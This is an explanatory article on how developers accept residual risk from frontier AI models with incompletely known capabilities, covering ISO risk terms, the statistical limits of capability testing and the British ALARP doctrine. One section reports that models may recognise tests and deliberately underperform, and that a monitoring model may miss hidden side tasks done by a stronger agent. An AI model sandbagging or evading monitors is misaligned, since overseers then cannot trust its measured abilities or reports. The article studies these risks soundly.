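# Accepting residual risk from AI systems whose dangerous capabilities are not fully known

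## What it means to accept a residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product or activity once its safeguards are in place. A chemical plant with relief valves can still explode, and an approved drug can still injure a few people who take it. Anyone who goes ahead anyway accepts the remaining risk. Engineers and regulators have long made such decisions and have standard procedures for them.

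Each time a developer trains a powerful AI model, it tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. It adds safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, and then decides whether to release the model. AI differs from other technologies in how little the developer may know about what it is releasing. A model acquires its abilities from very large amounts of training data, without anyone specifying them one by one, and some are discovered only after release. A developer that releases a model therefore accepts a residual risk that it cannot fully describe.

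### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a manual for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. ISO's general vocabulary for managers, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including welcome effects.

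The difference matters to an AI company. In the managers' sense, a missed sales target is a risk, and a stranger's death is one only if it affects somebody's objectives. Under Guide 51, the death counts in its own right. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives Guide 51 priority on matters of substance. The paper is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

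Inherent risk is the risk a system poses before safeguards are considered, and residual risk is what remains after them. An acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for which residual risks an organisation may accept. The Bureau of Indian Standards defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". For an AI release, that has to mean that someone with authority decides to proceed and records the decision.

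### Accepting, tolerating, transferring and ignoring

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguished accepting a risk from tolerating it in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). In HSE's usage, accepting a risk means being ready to take it more or less as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. Ignoring a risk means treating it as negligible, as most people treat the one-in-ten-million chance of being killed by lightning in a given year.

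Unlike HSE, ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. In the general ISO vocabulary, an accepted risk stays under monitoring and review, so ISO's acceptance is rather close to HSE's toleration. This meaning also suits AI better, because a developer that took a risk "as it is" and stopped monitoring it would soon have an outdated view of it. "Risk tolerance" is a separate term, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses for a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed.

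Transferring a risk, which ISO calls sharing it, means agreeing with other parties on how to distribute it, through insurance or some other contract. An AI developer can insure itself against lawsuits, or write terms of service that make its customers liable. These contracts change who pays for harm, but they don't lower the chance that a bystander, who never agreed to them, gets hurt. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm.

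Unlike all of these, ignoring a risk requires no decision. A company that never asked whether its model could design a toxin has not accepted the risk that it can, but people outside the company still bear that risk.

### The standard loop

ISO 31000 is the international standard on managing any kind of risk in any organisation, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2020) is an identical national edition. The procedure in ISO 31000 is close to the one in Guide 51, which is about the safety of products and systems. Suppose a developer applies the combined procedure to a new model that is good at finding flaws in software.

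1. **Set the criteria.** The developer settles which decision it is making, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how much risk it may take.
2. **Identify the hazards.** Under Guide 51 this work starts with people: who will use the product, what they are meant to do with it, and what misuse one can readily predict. The hazards come after that. One here is that a criminal uses the model to find a hole in a hospital's software before the hospital can close it.
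3. **Analyse.** The developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, how well existing controls work, and how confident it is in the estimates.
4. **Evaluate.** It compares the estimates with the criteria. It may then do nothing further, keep its present controls, look for new ones, study the risk more closely, or reconsider what it was trying to achieve.
5. **Reduce.** Guide 51 has a fixed order of preference: a safer design first, then guards, then information for the user. Design tends to keep working, whereas guards fail and people disregard instructions. For a model, a change of design might be removing hazardous material from the training data, a guard might be a filter on requests, and the information might be a usage policy.
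6. **Re-evaluate.** The developer checks whether the safeguard worked and whether it brought new risks of its own. If the remainder still fails the criterion, the developer goes back to step 5.
7. **Accept.** It documents the remaining risk, makes sure that the decision makers know its nature and extent, and keeps it under review.

Refusal is possible throughout. ISO's term for it is risk avoidance, an informed decision to stay out of an activity or withdraw from it.

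ISO 31000 puts the criteria first without giving a reason, but there are two good reasons to do so. The first is that the comparison in step 4 is uninformative if the people making it can choose the criterion after seeing the result. A team that has just estimated a 3 per cent chance of serious misuse can easily argue that 5 per cent was always the sensible limit. The temptation is particularly strong in AI because the results arrive after the company has paid for the training run and perhaps announced a launch. The second reason is that the criterion determines what to measure. For example, a limit on expected deaths requires different evidence from a limit on the model's score in a hacking exercise.

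An organisation that doesn't write down a criterion still applies one. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they recommend. They argue that developers instead set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, in a form that most outsiders cannot read. They propose setting the tolerance, the harm scenarios and the required safeguards before the final training run, leaving only the measurements and the search for unanticipated hazards until afterwards. Their main argument for this timetable is that it spares developers delay, but it would also protect the comparison in step 4.

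The rule that criteria should be set before results are known has limits. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should review its criteria continually and amend them if necessary. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that a frontier developer can easily tell when it knows enough to set even its objectives. A developer that discovers an ability nobody foresaw may have no criterion that covers it, and will have to write one after seeing the result. That seems unavoidable, but loosening an existing criterion for a model that has just failed it is a different matter.

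### What unknown capabilities do to the loop

ISO/IEC prescribe the loop "for each hazard". The estimate of residual risk is therefore built up from a list, and in its simplest form it is a sum:

R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ × (1 − eᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the yearly probability of harm from hazard i without safeguards, sᵢ is the severity of that harm, and eᵢ is the fraction of it that the safeguards prevent. Real assessments are messier because hazards interact, many harms have no common unit, and some developers judge risks only one at a time. But any method that works through a list of hazards has the same weakness. A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the total, just as if someone had shown it to be impossible.

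Suppose a developer lists two hazards, with expected damage of $100 million and $40 million a year before safeguards. Its safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the first and half of the second, so the computed residual risk is $10 million plus $20 million, which meets a criterion of $50 million. Suppose the model also has a third dangerous ability that nobody listed, with expected damage of $200 million a year. No one has built a safeguard for it, so unless a general precaution happens to catch it, its residual risk equals its inherent risk. The actual residual risk is then $230 million. The unlisted hazard made up 59 per cent of the total before safeguards and makes up 87 per cent after them. Each further turn of the loop reduces only the risk from hazards the developer knows about.

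A note to the Bureau of Indian Standards definition says that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Similarly, ISO/IEC explains that "safe" means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards, as is popularly believed. Residual risk as defined is therefore larger than residual risk as computed, and an official who signs off the computed risk can easily believe that it is all of the residual risk.

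Psychologists have evidence that people are bad at noticing what a list of possible failures leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of a tree. Splitting one branch into two also made its causes seem more important. Adding an "all other causes" branch only partly solves the problem of omissions. When experimenters remove branches from a tree, people do not move all of the lost probability to "all other", a shortfall that Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to explain in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. Neither study concerned AI, but a register of AI hazards is the same kind of object, and its readers would probably not do much better.

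### Three cases of unknown capability

People use "unknown capability" for three situations, and each leaves a different mark on the list.

A developer may know that a model has a dangerous capability without knowing how much harm it could cause. Ziosi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a moderately resourced criminal group attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using AI to harvest e-mail addresses, generate the malicious code and write convincing messages. A tester can establish that a model does these things, but estimating how many more attacks succeed as a result, and what they cost, is far harder. The developer can still list the hazard with a wide range of estimated harm, and a cautious developer can use the upper end of that range in its risk calculation.

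**A suspected capability that tests have not found** may be absent, or the tests may have missed it, for example because the testers gave the model fewer attempts or poorer tools than its eventual users will have. This hazard is also on the list, and it would be a mistake to write zero beside it because nothing showed up. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin below the limit to allow for errors of this sort.

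Some dangerous capabilities are missing from the list of hazards because nobody has thought of them. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, the ability of a model to take in very long inputs. An assessor who considered only the biological knowledge a model learned in training would miss that it can also pick up dangerous knowledge from material a user gives it. They recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for hazards without keeping to predefined categories. Any hazard the testers find goes onto the list as a known capability of unknown size, but if they find nothing, the developer has learned rather little about how much is left to find.

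The last case is also hard to fit into the definition of acceptance. ISO's wording requires an informed decision about a *particular* risk, and nobody can make such a decision about a hazard that nobody has imagined. A developer can know that its list is incomplete and go ahead anyway. The standards understate how hard it is to determine whether that developer has accepted the missing risks or only ignored them.

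### Deep uncertainty

The loop works well for ordinary risk. People know how lightning kills, have long records of how often it does, and agree that the deaths are bad. Aviation regulators can demand fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because engineers largely agree on how aircraft fail.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-range policy for the American research institute RAND, defined the contrasting condition. Uncertainty is deep when the analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

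- which models describe how the variables in a system interact;
- which probability distributions represent the uncertainty about the key variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The RAND researchers took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had applied it to climate policy, but wrote their own definition. In 1921 Frank Knight had drawn a related distinction between risk and "uncertainty", by which he meant unknown factors that quantifiable probabilities describe poorly. The RAND definition is wider than Knight's in two respects. It covers disagreement between parties even if each is sure of its own answer, and the disagreement may be about values rather than facts.

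AI releases can meet all of these conditions. With the model that finds software flaws, for example, specialists may disagree about whether it helps attackers more than defenders, which is a dispute about the causal model. They may agree on that but have no basis for estimating the probability of a major attack. Or they may agree on both and still differ over how much disruption to hospitals the model's benefits could justify. A known capability of unknown size need not raise any of these problems if experts agree on how the harm arises and differ only over a number within a range. With a capability nobody has thought of, the causal model is missing a part that no one can identify.

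Under deep uncertainty, the loop still produces answers, but they deserve less trust. Lempert and colleagues describe two ways in which conventional analysis goes wrong. The people responsible may fail to agree on its assumptions, which leads to gridlock. Or they may agree, and the analysis recommends a policy that suits the expected future but fails if a different one occurs. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that methods built on prediction can undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions. ISO 31000 offers only a little help here. Standards Malaysia's edition says that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify and suggests combining several techniques when the consequences are severe.

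### Three families of criteria

Organisations judge residual risks by three main kinds of criteria. Under the British doctrine of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk appetite statement sets out the amount and type of risk that an organisation, usually through its board, is willing to take to pursue its aims. A capability threshold, the criterion frontier AI developers use most, specifies a model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or stops the release.

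## How far testing can bound what a system can do

A developer's list of hazards depends on what it knows about its model's abilities, and most of that knowledge comes from tests. A success in a test is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a practice network once, the testers have shown that it has the ability, as long as they check that it didn't cheat. If it fails, they have shown only that it doesn't often succeed at those tasks with those instructions and tools. It might still succeed with better instructions, other software or further training. The first step in an acceptance decision is to sort out what the evidence rules in, rules out and leaves open.

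### What a run of failures shows

Suppose testers ask a model n times to write a working attack on one piece of software, and it fails every time. Call its chance of success on a single attempt p. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A larger p makes such a run less likely, so the testers can look for the value of p at which the run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

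(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails all n runs of a test, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 failures the bound is 1 per cent, because a model with a higher success rate would fail all 300 runs less than one time in twenty. The bound holds only for the elicitation the testers used, meaning the prompts, tools or extra training with which they tried to bring out what the model can do.

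The test alone cannot give the probability that the model has the ability, though people easily misread the 1 per cent as that probability. To calculate it, the testers would also need to estimate, before the test, how likely the ability was and how often a model with it would succeed. Suppose they start at even odds. If a model with the ability would succeed in 2 per cent of runs, 300 failures cut the probability that it has the ability to about 0.2 per cent. If it would succeed in only 0.2 per cent of runs, the same 300 failures leave that probability at about 35 per cent.

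A success rate of 1 per cent may also be enough for an attacker. Someone who can try 300 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success at that rate. For tasks such as breaking into a computer, where success is obvious and attempts take little effort, the bound has to be far below 1 per cent to be very reassuring.

The assumption that runs are independent is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, runs each model six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a single task therefore shows a lot about that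 task but rather little about similar tasks. A team that wants to bound a model's general ability to attack software learns more from 300 different targets than from 300 attempts on one. Even for a single task, six failures in six runs are weak evidence that the model can't do it, because the exact formula (the approximation is poor for small n) gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the success rate, at 95 per cent confidence.

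### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Under the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours.

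Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which start from the observer's prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. An observer with no prior belief who has watched a program run without failing should give it even odds of running as long again without failure. This observer must therefore watch the program run for a billion hours before giving it even odds of running for a billion more. Starting with a strong belief in the program's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand has to believe more or less from the start that the program will meet the requirement.

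Littlewood and Strigini point out that the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours excluded software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also concedes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Yet even very low failure rates matter when a system is widely used. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure over 30 years. An AI service that handles 100 million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in a million would give 100 dangerous answers a day.

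AI developers have one advantage over the builders of flight computers, which is that they can run many tests quickly. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes practical when a system needs few inputs in use and each input can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would take 16 days. A developer can similarly send three million short prompts to many copies of a model at once and bound the rate of some bad answer at one in a million.

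This works less well for dangerous abilities. Someone has to judge every answer, which Butler and Finelli say often takes much longer than producing it. A task that occupies an agent for a day is also too expensive to run a million times. More importantly, the bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies greatly between users, and that nobody knows how to use a figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. They had ordinary users in mind, whereas a malicious user deliberately searches for inputs that the test left out.

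### Weak elicitation and later tools

Reliability engineers can test a system against a specification of correct behaviour, but there is no equivalent for interpreting a model's failure on a test of a dangerous ability. A poor prompt and a missing ability produce the same score. Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) conclude in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. They reviewed the safety policies of five developers and found that several treat measured performance as if it were everything that later use or further training could bring out. They also found that all five fail to account properly for false negatives, cases where the test misses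 an ability the model has.

One can accept this part of the argument without sharing their pessimism, because METR's own practice supports it. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. It chooses a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and makes adjustments to deal with "spurious failures". It then starts the roughly 1,000 runs that count, each with limits on time and on the amount of text. The preparation is necessary because raw failures are not reliable evidence that a model is unable to do a task.

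METR's whole testing process takes at least one to two weeks. A model's users, who may number in the millions, have months or years, and they will have scaffolds and tools that did not exist when the model was tested. Anyone who can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, can train it on the very task it failed. In the policy that Collman and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI planned to test versions of its models specially adapted to each dangerous field, as the "worst known case". This is clearly better than testing only the version on sale, but it covers only the adaptation methods that the testers know about.

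### Models that recognise a test

AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26. METR was describing tests of propensity, which examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It added that capable models may also hold back in other evaluations, so that their scores understate their ability.

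The rule of three would not hold if a model deliberately underperformed, because the rule depends on the 300 failures being independent. If the model fails because it has recognised the test, all the failures have the same cause, and another 3,000 runs would add no evidence about what it can do.

Testers have ways to look for deliberate underperformance. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had built the model, and the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such evidence makes a low score more informative, but it relies on the model's written reasoning being a fair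 guide to what it is doing, and on the reviewer being good enough to spot a problem. In a later METR experiment, agents carried out a hidden side task while a second model watched for it, and detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This is a problem for anyone testing the strongest model in the world, because no stronger one is available to review it. METR expected that extending the GPT-5 approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

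### Benchmarks that run out

A model can also do too well for a test to be informative. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on them, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50 per cent, so METR needs tasks that the model fails. As models improve, the test set becomes saturated, meaning that it has too few of these tasks to locate the horizon.

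The uncertainty grew quickly during 2026, even though METR (2026) added tasks to its test set in January. The extra tasks lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

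An interval that runs up to 66 hours is of little use as an upper bound. The published horizon also understates what an attacker who can retry could do, because it marks the task length at which a model fails half the time and leaves out the much longer tasks that the model completes one time in a hundred.

METR updated the measure in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks allow the measure to cover more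 capable models, but METR will presumably have to keep adding them. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, and if horizons double every four months, models will go from a 16-hour horizon to a 32-hour one in that time.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement and can't be marked by a program, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Because people have to mark these tasks, the samples are small, so the results are weak evidence of a limit on what models can do. If staff had marked 20 designs and found none useful, the upper bound on the success rate would still be about 14 per cent. Programs also can't mark many of the abilities that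 worry people most, such as manipulating someone over several weeks.

### Changes between generations

Test results also go out of date with each new model. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. On the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, it would have risen to between six and seven hours. In January Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40, but by March she thought these figures much too conservative.

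Noise could account for much of the jump, because the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra herself did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. It is still hard to see how anyone could have used the results for Opus 4.5 to bound what its successor would do ten weeks later. A developer that extends one model's clearance to the next has no test to support that decision.

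### When tests overstate ability

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks can overstate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI performance in their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself gives some of the reasons, noting that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that agents do worse on messier tasks or when people judge the work as a whole.

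Naam's comparison narrows the claim that tests give lower bounds but doesn't refute it. A success shows that the model can do the task the testers set, but not that it could do the corresponding thing in a real hospital network. Ordinary office use is also a poor guide to the most a model can do, since employees aren't trying to find its limits. A developer can therefore overestimate the harm from an ability it has measured while missing an ability it hasn't, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

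### What can still support an upper bound

Testing can't prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Other kinds of evidence can justify a lower estimate of the chance that it has one, but all of them can be misleading.

Many harmful projects need several steps. An attack on a company, for example, might require finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and staying unnoticed inside the network. If a model can't manage the easiest of these steps even with expert help, it probably can't manage the whole attack. Tests for precursor abilities rely on this reasoning, and Collman and colleagues count such tests among the better features of Anthropic's policy. The conclusion is only as good as the account of how the steps fit together, a weakness Littlewood and Strigini also found in attempts to calculate a program's reliability from that of its parts. The model may take a route that skips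 the step, or a human accomplice or another program may supply it.

A skilled outside team with good access, plenty of time and no stake in the release can come closer to matching a determined attacker's effort to elicit dangerous capabilities. If that team also fails, there is stronger evidence that the system lacks them. Mechanical engineers similarly overload a part to show that it will survive normal use, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works because the strain on a part varies smoothly and the engineer can measure it, whereas software fails on odd combinations of events. A model may therefore show no dangerous capability on a hundred clever prompts and still show one on the next, even if that prompt is no cleverer.

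Outsiders also depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. This is a useful safeguard, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

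If abilities grow at a steady rate, a developer can estimate how far the next model is likely to get. METR's trend has held up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

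A safety margin depends on both the current horizon and how fast it is growing. Suppose a developer estimates the current horizon at 30 hours and expects it to double every four months. In six months it would be about 85 hours, or nearly 200 if the starting estimate was too low by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate may also change. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and it cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up. A trend measured on software tasks may therefore not hold for, say, a model's skill at planning a biology experiment.

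A developer can limit access to a model by keeping it on its own computers, filtering requests, refusing to let customers fine-tune it and capping the number of attempts. These controls bring the conditions of use closer to those of the test, so the test result applies more directly. If each attempt has a less than 1 per cent chance of success and a user gets only five attempts, that user's chance of succeeding stays below 5 per cent. The controls limit what people can get out of the model but don't change its abilities, so the limit lasts only as long as the controls do. Users can open more accounts, and thieves can copy the model. Collman and colleagues say that protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, tend to fail within days or minutes of release. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, these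 controls no longer apply to anyone who runs a copy.

A developer will usually have several of these supports, along with a record of earlier models that caused no disaster. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record is weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing was known about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good releases, the next one still has a one-in-twelve chance of going wrong. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance between programs.

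In their analysis, combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence only modestly. One reason is that safeguards and checks fail together more often than people expect. Engineers had hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program, so that one version would work where another failed. Experiments showed that this improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that cause one version to fail tend to be hard for the others too. The same probably applies to testing AI. Two teams that use the same published elicitation methods will tend to miss the same abilities, and a model that recognises one team's test may well recognise the other's.

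## The ALARP test and its limits

After testing, a developer is usually left with a range of possible risks and must still decide how much more to spend on safety before going ahead. British law handles such decisions with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the duty to keep reducing a risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule applies to mines, chemical plants, railways and nuclear reactors, and some safety engineers now want frontier AI developers to follow it too.

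### The legal test

ALARP goes back to a mining accident. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a man called Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. According to *Reasonably Practicable*, the Barbados Labour Department's guide to the case law, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been "reasonably practicable", according to a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017).

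In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the amount of risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner has a defence only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. It must therefore adopt a safeguard even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. The owner also bears the burden of proof, and an owner that has never estimated a risk will find it hard to prove that the risk was insignificant.

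The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 turned this into a general duty. A committee under Lord Robens had concluded that an ever-growing body of detailed rules could not make work safe, and that the people who create risks should be responsible for them. The Act obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". ALARP is the nuclear industry's everyday term for this duty, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. The regulator, HSE, set out how it applies the law in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* defends the qualification on the ground that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, so nobody could fulfil an unqualified duty.

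The European Commission thought the qualification required too little of employers. A European directive of 1989 required them to ensure safety in every aspect related to work, without reference to what was practicable. According to HSE, the Commission took Britain to court over the wording in March 2005 and lost in June 2007. In case C-127/05, the European Court of Justice (2007) held that the directive imposed a general duty but did not require no-fault liability, according to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*. No-fault liability would have made employers answer for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

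The ruling was a narrow victory for ALARP. In an extract in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the judges complain that the Commission had not properly explained what it thought the employer's duty contained. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, found the judgment's language obscure even by the Court's standards. But the ruling did preserve the British treatment of residual risk, under which an employer that has done everything reasonably practicable still has a defence if the remaining risk leads to an accident.

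### The three regions and their limits

The Edwards test has no ceiling. On its own, it would allow a very high risk as long as the next safeguard was expensive enough. HSE dealt with this in its document on nuclear power stations, which grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. By the 1992 revision, HSE could report that regulators were increasingly applying the same approach to other major industrial risks. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions:

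- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable if ALARP.** The activity may continue if those responsible have assessed the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for more, but the duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution remains.

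HSE sets numerical boundaries only for risks of death. For comparison, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's review of other dangerous industries for the International Center for Future Generations, gives American and French limits for nuclear reactors. The last row of the table is the aviation requirement.

| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death, top of the tolerable region (Britain) | 1 in 1,000 a year |
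| Risk of death imposed on a member of the public, top of the tolerable region (Britain) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Anyone's risk of death, top of the broadly acceptable region (Britain) | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more (Britain) | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Damage to a reactor core (United States) | 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor |
| Damage to a reactor core (France) | 1 in 100,000 a year per reactor |
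| Large release of radioactivity (United States) | 1 in 1,000,000 a year per reactor |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |

These figures measure different things, so a smaller number does not always mean a stricter rule. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the aviation requirement would fail catastrophically about once in 330,000 years. The aviation requirement limits failures of a machine, whereas the first three rows limit the risk to a person from whatever source is being assessed.

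The British limits on individual risk are rarely decisive. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. HSE calls the limits guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. Some practitioners think industry has taken them too literally, including the engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. In practice, the duty to keep reducing risks that are already under the limit usually matters more.

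HSE will also act on risks that are very small on average. Between 1994 and 1999, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action because unscrupulous landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

HSE derived its limit for accidents with many deaths from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. The limit rests on a political judgment: Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not hold for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It would presumably say the same of AI models, whose risks no parliament has yet considered in a comparable way.

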